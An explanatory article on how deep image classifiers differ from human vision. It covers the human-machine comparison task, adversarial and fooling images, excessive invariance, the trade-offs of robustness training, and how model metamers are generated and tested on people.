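# How deep image classifiers differ from human vision: metamers, unfamiliar images and the several kinds of robustness

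## How image classifiers work and how they are compared with people

An image classifier is a computer program, today almost always a deep neural network, that scores an image for each category in a fixed list and labels it with the highest-scoring category. Classifiers recognize traffic signs and help to screen medical scans, and some psychologists and neuroscientists use them as models of human vision. In 2012 a network called AlexNet unexpectedly won the field's main competition, and within a few years networks matched or beat people at naming the objects in ordinary photographs. People and networks still respond differently to many other images. This section explains how a classifier gets from pixels to a label and how researchers give people and programs the same test.

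### From pixels to a label

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers. Many of the classifiers in this literature take images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. These pass through a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Researchers can read off the activations at any point, or stage, in the chain.

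The last layer holds one number, z, for each category. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores. The score of category i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j. The scores are positive and add up to one, so people usually treat them as probabilities. The formula has no entry for "none of these", so some category gets the highest score even when the picture shows only television static.

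The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The network processes a labelled photograph, a loss function measures how far the score of the correct category falls short, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Training repeats these steps over many passes through a large collection of photographs. The procedure doesn't specify which features of a dog the network should use, so the network can learn any pattern that goes along with the label in the training photographs.

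Image classifiers are usually trained and tested on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Some classes are very narrow, including more than a hundred dog breeds. The usual measure of performance is top-1 error, the share of test photographs on which the highest-scoring class differs from the label. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured a top-1 error of just under 10% for EVA-02, a leading classifier, on 31,250 photographs from 625 of the classes. They also had annotators relabel those photographs, and in about 14% of cases the new labels did not include the original one. On nearly 6% of the photographs, EVA-02 gave an original label that the annotators had rejected. A very good ImageNet score is therefore partly due to matching wrong labels, and a difference of a point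 or two between good models means little.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers both recur in the experiments. A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Its early stages respond to small patches, and its later stages combine these into larger patterns. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, is the most commonly used network of this kind. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then lets each patch use information from every other, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer.

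OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known image-text model. It combines an image network and a text network, which were trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. Training pushed the two networks to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its own text, and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes out the category names and picks the one whose list is most similar to the image's, so the categories can change without retraining. More recent chat models such as GPT-4o and Gemini also accept images, but they answer in free text, which someone then has to match to a category.

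An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the model's answer. In adversarial training, developers generate such images during training and teach the model to classify them as people do.

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training images and its test images, such as when a network trained on photographs has to label sketches. Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) when images of its kind are absent from the training set or very rare in it.

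### The 16-way task

Asking volunteers to choose among 1,000 classes is impractical, and few people know a hundred breeds of dog. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) therefore used 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). Participants sat in a dark room with a chin rest. They saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 milliseconds, and a mask of visual noise for another 200 milliseconds. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Only three to six people took part in each experiment, but each completed more than a thousand trials under tightly controlled conditions.

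The mask is meant to limit feedback in the brain, where signals also travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones and can refine a first impression. The networks in the study made a single forward pass, without such feedback. Showing a person an image for 200 milliseconds and then covering it with noise is about as close as an experimenter can get to switching the feedback off.

The network's fine classes have to be pooled into the same 16 categories. In 2018 the team added up the scores of all the fine classes in each category, which favours categories with many classes. For example, if a network's scores total 0.40 spread evenly over 100 dog breeds and 0.30 over the two classes of another category, summing gives "dog". Averaging gives the other category, because its mean score is 0.15 and dog's is 0.004. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the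 gap between human and machine vision*, used the average, which is the correct rule when all 16 categories are equally likely, as they were in the test. The 16 categories cover only 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and scores for the other 773 are ignored. A network that gives its highest score to "toaster" is therefore still marked correct on an oven image if it ranks oven above the other 15 categories.

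In the 2021 version, several people also saw exactly the same images, so researchers can compare people and models image by image. It covers 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, with 85,120 trials from 90 people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses 14 of the 17 sets to compare 31 models with people.

### Performance, competence and a checklist

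Suppose people score 90% on such a test and a network scores 60%. The gap could reflect a real difference in how they process images, or just something about the test. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A native speaker who gets lost in a long, tangled sentence still knows the grammar but can't hold the whole sentence in memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with networks had almost entirely neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants depend on it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. This suggests that they do know about gravity but lack the motor control to show it.

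Firestone proposed three ways to make the comparison fairer. Experimenters can put human limits on machines, for instance by passing the network's images through a model of the retina. They can restrict people to what the machine can do, such as choosing from a short list of permitted answers. Where equal conditions would be unfair, they can give each side the version of the task that suits it. Because "performance" could become an excuse for every failure, Firestone recommends removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the difference goes away.

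Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, turned similar concerns into a checklist:

- Isolate the property under study, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
- Align the experimental conditions on both sides.
- Separate mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary.
- Test whether a finding holds beyond the one task and dataset.
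- Resist the pull of the human point of view, in the design as well as in the interpretation.

Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, a task that people are thought to solve by following the line all the way round. The network reached 99.95% accuracy, against 88% for people. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the experimenters changed the thickness of the lines, which suggests that it had not learned what "closed" means. A second network, restricted to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still got close to 90%, largely because it could identify open outlines from a loose end on a short line. Human bias can also lead people to underrate machines. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do.

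Even a careful application of the distinction can lead to a wrong conclusion. Firestone's main example of a difference that remains under fair testing was judging whether two abstract shapes are the same. Junkyung Kim and colleagues had found that convolutional networks performed at or near chance on this task, which people find trivial. Funke and colleagues pointed out that those networks had at most six layers. Their own ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, reached high accuracy on same-different problems after 28,000 examples. With only 1,000 examples, it did worse on these problems than on problems about spatial arrangement, but people have a lifetime of visual experience, so comparing them with a network given so few examples is unfair.

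### How the choice of images can create a gap

The clearest case on the checklist concerns the "recognition gap". In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until fewer than half of their participants could name the object. Recognition fell suddenly from one step to the next, and the recognition gap is the size of that fall. If 90% of people can name the object in the smallest recognisable crop and 20% can name it in the next one down, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms tested on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack.

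But people had selected those crops. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network to select the crops. At each step they kept the crop on which the network scored best, and they stopped when its probability for the correct category fell below one half. On crops from the same photographs, the network's gap was 0.99.

The procedure explains much of this. The observer used to select the crops always shows some drop, because the search stops where that observer crosses the 50% line, but the other observer may not. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since one is a share of people and the other is a single network's probability, so 0.99 against 0.71 does not show that the network is more sensitive. The results support a narrower claim than Ullman's, that people and networks both fail abruptly when an image gets too small but need different fragments of it.

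### Response options

The list of permitted answers can distort the comparison just as much. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", but they have no way to answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with a handful of ImageNet labels, people chose the network's label more often than chance. This makes the error less strange, though people can match the network more often than chance and still frequently disagree with it. The response screen can also affect people's answers, and critics have disputed the icons used in a well-known experiment on texture.

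A chat model's score depends on how it is tested. Kisel and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, the full list of 1,000 classes and counted any answer outside the list as wrong. It scored 43%. On the same photographs, the score rose to 53% when they matched the stray answers to the nearest class on the list, and to 62% when they let the model describe each image without the list and then matched its answer to a class. Multiple-choice questions inflate scores further, but replacing random wrong options with classes that are easy to confuse with the right one lowered models' scores by 10 to 15%.

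### Exposure time

A network that makes one forward pass has no direct equivalent of viewing time, so the experimenter has to decide how long people may look at each image. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) show how much viewing time affects the comparison. They rendered 51 objects upright and in odd rotations, and asked 24 people and a range of models to choose between two labels for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

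| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

On rotated objects, people lead the vision networks by 32 points with unlimited viewing time, 21 points at 150 milliseconds and fewer than 3 points at 40 milliseconds. In the unlimited condition, people also had the two labels in front of them from the start, saw no mask, and had already seen the same images once in the timed round, so the extra time may not explain all of the gain. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is cleaner, and there the lead grew by almost 19 points.

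Image selection also affected this comparison, widening the gap between people and networks but not creating it. Nearly half of the rotated images were included because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and the incorrect answer choice usually came from EfficientNet's guesses. The five networks averaged 80% on the rotations that EfficientNet had got right and 54% on the others, while people with unlimited time did about equally well on both.

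The 200-millisecond viewing time in the 16-way task therefore matters for any claim that a model beats people on it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people might do better with more time, and they described their comparison as one with human "feedforward" performance, meaning recognition at a glance. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured an image's difficulty by how long people needed to see it to name the object. The Decoder reported that viewing times ranged from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds.

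When a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, the length of that reasoning can serve as a rough counterpart to human reaction time. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) compares the two by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces as it reasons. Tokens cannot be converted into milliseconds, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. The paper treats a single-pass answer as the nearest match to a brief human glance.

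## Two opposite failures: too sensitive and too invariant

Two observers can get the same score on a fair test and still respond to different things in the images. A classifier may be too sensitive, changing its answer when people see no change, and also too invariant, keeping its answer when people see a completely different picture.

An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a system's response the same. If F_i(x) is a network's activations at stage i for input image x, the network is invariant at that stage to a change d when F_i(x + d) = F_i(x). *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls the set of all images that share x's activations at a stage the pre-image of x at that stage. It defines the same kind of set for the z values in the last layer and for the final label.

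In a network without feedback, the sets of images that produce identical activations can only stay the same or grow from one stage to the next. If two images produce identical activations at one stage, every later stage receives identical input and cannot recover the difference. Replacing negative totals with zero can remove differences in this way, because −3 and −7 both become 0. A classifier needs some invariance, since a dog is still a dog when it moves to the left of the picture, but invariances that differ from people's cause problems.

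### Four sets of images

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, compare people and models by considering four sets of images around a reference picture. If the reference is a photograph of a dog, the sets are:

- images that people cannot tell from the photograph;
- images that people would also call a dog;
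- images that produce the same activations as the photograph at a chosen stage of the model;
- images that the model also labels "dog".

Adversarial examples, model metamers and fooling images fit into this scheme differently. Model metamers are synthetic images that produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of the model. Fooling images are meaningless patterns that a model labels as objects with high confidence.

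| Image | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | See no difference from the photograph | Gives a different label |
| Model metamer | May or may not see a dog | Has nearly the same activations at the chosen stage |
| Fooling image | See no dog | Labels it "dog" with high confidence |

A model has no adversarial examples around the photograph if it labels as "dog" every image that people can't tell apart from the photograph. Its metamers are all recognizable if people see a dog in every image with matching activations. Neither condition guarantees the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that labels everything "dog". It has no adversarial examples because no alteration can change its label, even one that removes the dog. The opposite extreme is a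 stage that copies its input. Its only exact metamer is the photograph itself, but a later stage could still respond too strongly to a tiny alteration.

Real networks show a similar separation. Among 25 adversarially trained models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's robustness and how often people recognized its metamers (0.31), although adversarially trained models as a group had more recognizable metamers than ordinary ones.

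### A linear example

A very simple classifier can be both too sensitive and too invariant. Suppose it computes z = w·x, the weighted sum of the 150,528 input values, and labels an image dog if z is positive and cat if z is negative. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the input values range from 0 to 1.

We can start with a cat photograph that has z = −2.95 and change every value by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. We raise the value where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative. Each change adds 0.01/255 to z, so z rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. The new z is +2.95, and the classifier goes from 95% confidence in "cat" to 95% confidence in "dog". If the steps went up or down at random, most of them would cancel, and z would typically move by only about 0.015.

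Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that deep networks have adversarial examples for the same reason. Their "fast gradient sign method" finds the direction in which changing each input value increases the loss, then moves every value a small step that way. In their best-known example, people still see a panda, but the network labels the image "gibbon". The method works well, but the explanation is incomplete at best, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks are significantly less linear along these directions than along random ones.

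The same toy classifier is also extremely invariant. Fixing z at one value imposes a single equation on 150,528 unknowns, so the image can still vary in 150,527 dimensions. The altered cat picture gives exactly the same response as any dog photograph with z = +2.95, so it is an adversarial example relative to the original cat picture and a metamer of the dog photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues show more generally that if the size of the change is unlimited, the two failures can produce the same image, and the only difference is which picture it is compared with.

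Other weights could make z less sensitive, but a single total always leaves 150,527 dimensions in which the image can change without affecting it, and even 1,000 totals would leave at least 149,528. With several outputs, the weights form a matrix. Sensitivity depends on the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a change. Invariance depends on its smallest singular value and on its null space, the set of changes it reduces to zero. Jacobsen and colleagues noted in 2019 that these can vary independently, so correcting excessive sensitivity need not correct excessive invariance, or vice versa.

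### Fooling images

Adversarial examples start from a photograph, but *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) started from random images. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps the highest-scoring one for each category. One version mutated each pixel separately and produced images that looked like television static. The other computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes and repeated shapes.

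The static only partly succeeded in fooling AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. For the patterned images, the median was 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contain some feature of the object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but people who didn't know the label would not name the object.

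Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier divides the whole space of possible images into categories, and the region it assigns to a category may be far larger than the part that real photographs occupy. An image deep inside the region can get a very high score without resembling any of those photographs.

They also tried to fix the problem by adding a "fooling image" category and retraining the network. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of generator into the new category, so it had learned, at least in part, to detect the generator's style. After 15 rounds of retraining on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence.

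### Excessive invariance as a vulnerability

The 2018 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues makes a stronger case than fooling images do, because its images look close to natural photographs and are harder to dismiss as junk that no camera would record. They built an invertible network, which discards nothing until its final step, so any set of activations can be converted back into an image. Its error on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as that of ResNet-18, a small standard network. At the final step, 1,000 of the output numbers determine the label and the classifier ignores the rest.

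In one experiment, researchers took the 1,000 class scores an invertible network gave one photograph, combined them with the outputs the classifier ignored from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first in all 1,000 classes. The researchers could combine almost any image content with any set of scores this way. A gradient-based search found similar images with approximately matching scores for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the invertible design did not cause the problem.

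Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that defending against small changes addresses only half of the problem, because an attacker can also replace the object in an image without changing the label the network assigns. They attribute this second failure partly to cross-entropy, the standard loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence.

They tested this by adding a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position gave away the digit's class. A standard network made no errors on the training images but got 73.8% wrong when the pixel was missing, although the digits were still legible. The invertible network got 57.1% wrong without the pixel. A new loss, which penalized any information about the class in the ignored numbers, cut this to 34.7%, which is still a very high error rate for reading digits.

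### When robustness training goes too far

Adversarial training can itself create harmful invariance. It usually teaches a model to keep its label under any change up to a fixed size, ε, on the assumption that such changes never alter what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that when this assumption is false, the model can keep its label even though people would now label the image differently.

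One of the authors edited 50 MNIST digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The team then tested a model that was mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label for 87% of the ordinary test digits under any change within that limit. The proof was sound, but on the edited digits the model agreed with people only 12% of the time.

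The team also generated altered digits automatically. When alterations within the same limit changed people's answers, an undefended network matched the new answers 51% of the time, while five robust models matched them between 8% and 27% of the time. Models trained with a larger ε did worse, but even those trained with an ε below 0.1 were more vulnerable to this failure than an undefended network.

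Choosing ε more carefully can't fully solve the problem, because the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same distance as adding a little random noise, so an ε large enough to include the noisy image also includes the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same category closer together than images of different categories is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

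MNIST is a very simple dataset, and the team chose it because no other had models with strong robustness. The trade-off also concerns only the final label. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that the z values of robust models show the opposite pattern, since it is hard to find two images that people label differently but that have nearly the same z values. Adversarial training can therefore make a model's labels too invariant while making its internal activations more like human perception, which fits the more recognizable metamers that Feather and colleagues found.

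### Images that change for people but not for the model

An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a limited change to an image that makes the model give it a new label. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied the reverse, an attack that must change the image by at least a given amount while keeping the model's label correct. With the largest changes, small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, turned into coloured noise, but the model still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence. The study kept only images on which the attack succeeded, which was almost all of them.

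In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on the untouched photographs to 63% at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16, though the last figure is based on only 12 judgements. Random noise of the same size reduced recognition to 5%, so the altered images were not unusually hard for people. They were unusual because the model's answer stayed the same. Most of the other evidence on recognizability comes from networks used as substitutes for human viewers, such as CLIP, whose recognition rate fell to 24%.

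Adversarial training did not stop the attack. Even for a model that was 45% accurate under ordinary attacks, the label did not change on any image. This is unsurprising given the four sets, since adversarial training controls the model's predictions close to each photograph and this attack searches far away. But success here means only that the model's label stayed the same. The pilot did not compare images made from ordinary and adversarially trained models, so it does not show whether the training made the images easier for people to recognize.

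Monitoring the model's confidence doesn't detect these images either, because confidence is high on all of them. A detector that measured how far an image's activations lay from those of ordinary photographs caught all of them. When Borji added that distance to the attack's objective, the detection rate dropped to zero.

### Whether adversarial images mean anything to people

Nguyen and colleagues called their fooling images unrecognizable without testing this in a controlled experiment. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In most of their eight experiments, they told people that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the label. For 48 of the patterned images, people preferred the machine's label to a random alternative 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants chose the machine's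 label more often than chance. Results were similar when the question was simply "What is this?" People also beat chance on television static and on altered three-dimensional objects.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*) objected that 88% is the share of people who beat chance, which is a poor measure of how often they agreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses gets one right on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreeing. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count. The average agreement was about 10%, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence.

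Their new experiments showed that people's agreement with the network depended heavily on the options they were given. For example, the network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp, which also suited the picture. Across ten images with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time on average, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. Agreement also depended on the choice of image, and it fell below chance when the researchers used the least convincing fooling image for each category. The researchers also made new static images that AlexNet and ResNet-18 labelled confidently, and people's agreement with those labels was no better than chance on any of them.

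Dujmović and colleagues have the stronger argument. Zhou and Firestone showed that some fooling images contain features that people also associate with the label, so calling the images "totally unrecognizable" was too strong. But these features usually only help people rule out some labels, whereas the network picks one class out of 1,000 with near certainty. Zhou and Firestone themselves point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that a classifier cannot express the difference.

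Some of the changes that fool networks are almost invisible to people. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they attributed this to the limits of the eye rather than to how people recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail after changes of colour or pose, which people can see clearly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle changes can influence human judgements too, though the effect seems to be much smaller than in networks. In an earlier experiment that Dujmović and colleagues describe, people saw altered images for about 70 milliseconds, and their accuracy fell by less than 10%.

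## Model metamers: how they are made and what people see in them

Model metamers take their name from research on human colour vision. Most people have three types of cone cell in their eyes, and a cone's signal depends only on how strongly light excites it, not on which wavelengths the light contains. Two physically different lights therefore look identical if each type of cone responds equally to both. For example, a typical screen has no yellow light source, but it can combine red and green light so that the cones respond as they would to pure yellow. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Metamers show which physical differences between lights the eye discards, because those differences do not change the cones' signals.

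Textures can be metamers too. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli built a model of the middle stages of vision that keeps only summary statistics for each patch of an image, with larger patches further from the centre of gaze. They used it to generate pairs of images with matching statistics. People who kept their eyes on the centre could not tell the images in a pair apart, although the outer parts of both were badly scrambled. According to *MAME* (2025), Leon Gatys and colleagues later generated images in a similar way from statistics of a trained network's activations.

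In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to networks that recognize objects and spoken words. People generally could not recognize the metamers made from the deepest layers. Josh McDermott, the senior researcher on the project, told MIT News that if a model of speech recognition is good, two sounds that are the same to the model should also be the same word to a human listener. In their 2023 paper, Feather and colleagues extended the test to many more models and studied which changes to a model make its metamers easier to recognize.

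The test is more lenient than the one used in colour research, where people judge whether two lights look identical. Here they only have to name the object in the metamer. Most of the networks learned only to recognize objects, but someone comparing two pictures can use any visible difference, including those that don't matter for recognition. A model could therefore fail the stricter test even if it captured everything about how people recognize objects. A model that fails the lenient test would also fail the strict one, because anyone who can't recognize the object in a metamer can tell the metamer from the original photograph.

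### Making a metamer

The 2023 procedure has four steps:

1. Feed a photograph to the model and record every activation at the chosen stage. Call this list of numbers A.
2. Create a new image of random noise, a faint grey static with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Feed the new image to the model, record its activations A′ at the same stage, and measure how far they are from A.
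4. Change the image slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, then return to step 3. Stop after 24,000 changes.

The distance is the normalized Euclidean distance:

L = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a stage had two activations, 3 and 4 for the photograph and 3 and 3 for the new image. The difference would have length 1, A would have length 5, and L would be 0.2. Dividing by the length of A puts stages with large and small activations on the same scale.

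Step 4 uses the same kind of calculation as training, but it changes the image instead of the weights. Each of the first 3,000 changes can have a length of at most 1, or about 0.003 per value if spread evenly over the 150,528 input values. The limit then halves after every 3,000 changes. Some stages replace negative totals with zero, and a unit stuck at zero normally gives no indication of which way to change the image. When matching such a stage, the team therefore calculated the direction as if its negative totals had not been replaced.

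The formula has no term for how natural an image looks, so the result can look like noise. The linear classifier from the previous section shows how this happens. It reduces 150,528 values to one total, z, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose half of the weights are positive and a dog photograph has z = 2.95. The starting noise typically has a z within about 0.2 of zero. Changing each value by about 0.002 (half a step on the usual brightness scale) in the direction of its weight brings z up to 2.95. The image now matches the dog photograph exactly at that stage, but a person still sees the same static.

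Late stages of real networks compute much more than one total, but the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 has only 1,000 numbers. This small size can't fully explain why people often fail to recognize the network's metamers, because adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 have as many numbers at every stage, and people recognize their metamers much more often.

### Checking the match

The procedure never reaches an exact match, so Feather and colleagues showed people a metamer only if it met two conditions. The model had to give it the same label as the photograph, out of the 16 categories in the test, and the match at the chosen stage had to be much better than chance. They estimated chance by comparing the activations of a million random pairs of training images. A metamer had to fall outside the resulting range on each of three measures: two kinds of correlation and the signal-to-noise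 ratio. The signal-to-noise ratio is −20 log₁₀ L decibels, so an L of 0.01 corresponds to 40 decibels.

Most matches were very close. For 209 of the 219 vision-model stages studied, the average rank correlation between metamer and photograph at the model's final stage was above 0.99. The small remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognize. The team could not produce metamers for CLIP's classification step, so the CLIP results come only from its image network.

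### Why a match carries forward but not backward

In a network without feedback, a metamer that matches a photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage, because the later stages receive the same input. It can still differ from the photograph at earlier stages. For example, a unit at stage 5 that averages two activations from stage 4 produces 3 whether they are 2 and 4 or 1 and 5.

Some networks, including ResNets, have shortcuts that carry activations past several layers. If the procedure matched activations only on the main path, those on the shortcut could still differ and change the later stages. Feather and colleagues therefore made metamers only at points where all the paths had joined.

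Because a match at one stage carries forward to later stages, researchers can use metamers to find where a model starts to differ from people. If people recognize the metamers from one stage but not those from the next, the model has discarded something between the two that people need for recognition. Adversarial examples and ordinary classification errors don't reveal where the difference starts, since they show only that the final answer was wrong.

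People recognize metamers from a model's early stages because those stages discard little information, so the metamers look almost the same as the photograph. This recognition is therefore weak evidence that the model resembles human vision. A late-stage metamer that looks different from the photograph but still shows a recognizable dog is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the model ignores some of the same differences that people ignore.

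### The recognition test

Participants did the 16-way task online, with the image and the mask each shown for 300 milliseconds instead of 200. The images came from 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 per category. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from a single stage of a single model, so nobody could recognize a metamer from having seen its original.

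Online participants don't always pay attention, so the team screened them twice. People had to get at least 7 of 12 trial images right to enter the main experiment. The analysis included only those who also chose the right icon on at least 15 of 16 trials that just showed them one of the icons. Of the 341 people who entered one of the 12 vision experiments, 270 passed this second check. They recognized unaltered photographs at least as well as people in an earlier laboratory pilot, who scored 88.8% (guessing would give 6.25%).

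Most of the experiments had 20 to 23 participants. In the first experiment, each person saw about ten images for each model stage, so the result for a stage combines about 220 answers. That is too few to rank models whose metamers are almost equally recognizable, but enough to distinguish near-perfect recognition from guessing.

### Ten models with ordinary training or more data

The first experiment, with 22 participants, tested five networks trained on the standard ImageNet photographs. One of them, CORnet-S, has four main blocks named after areas of the primate visual system. The second experiment, with 21 participants, tested five networks trained on much more data: two versions of CLIP, a large vision transformer, and two networks, labelled SWSL below, that learned from public photographs with hashtags before further training on ImageNet.

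| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 1.3 million | 72.4% |
| CORnet-S | 1.3 million | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 1.3 million | 77.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 400 million | 59.8% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 400 million | 63.4% |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million, then ImageNet | 81.2% |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million, then ImageNet | 84.3% |
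| Large vision transformer | 14 million, then ImageNet | 84.4% |

For all ten models, people were worse at recognizing metamers from later stages, and their recognition was close to chance for those from the last stages. The models still recognized the metamers about as well as the photographs, as the procedure requires. Many of the late-stage images looked like coloured noise. People's recognition also declined for metamers from models that were more accurate or were trained on several hundred times as much data.

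People could also score near chance if they saw something definite but wrong, such as a dog in every cat metamer. To check, Feather and colleagues pooled the answers of 104 people to the AlexNet and ResNet-50 metamers, split the participants into halves, and compared the two halves' mistakes. At the late stages, the mistakes were no more alike than chance would produce. As far as the test could detect, people saw no object in these images, rather than the wrong one.

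The method used to search for metamers doesn't seem to explain the result either. The researchers made metamers of ResNet-50 with two optimization methods and showed them to ten people in a laboratory experiment. The two sets of images looked different, but people recognized them about equally badly. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognizable.

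The problem also appears in HMAX, an object recognition model that predates deep learning. Researchers designed it largely by hand, with alternating filtering and pooling stages inspired by cells in the visual cortex. It has far fewer stages than the deep networks, but 20 participants found metamers from its last stage about as hard to recognize as those from the networks' late stages.

### Training without labels and training against texture

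Category labels were one possible cause. A network that only has to output "dog" need not preserve anything else about the picture, and children don't learn to see from a million labelled photographs. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Training alters each photograph in several ways, such as cropping it or changing its colours, and adjusts the network to produce similar activations for all versions of the same photograph. Three of the networks were ResNet-50s and one was a variant of AlexNet.

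Some of these networks had more recognizable metamers at intermediate stages than networks trained with labels did, but at the final stages recognition again approached chance. The activations still contained plenty of information about the objects, since a simple classifier trained on the activations of the best of the four networks reached 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Self-supervised training explicitly teaches a network to ignore certain changes, and people can easily recognize an object despite them, but the network evidently learns to ignore many others as well.

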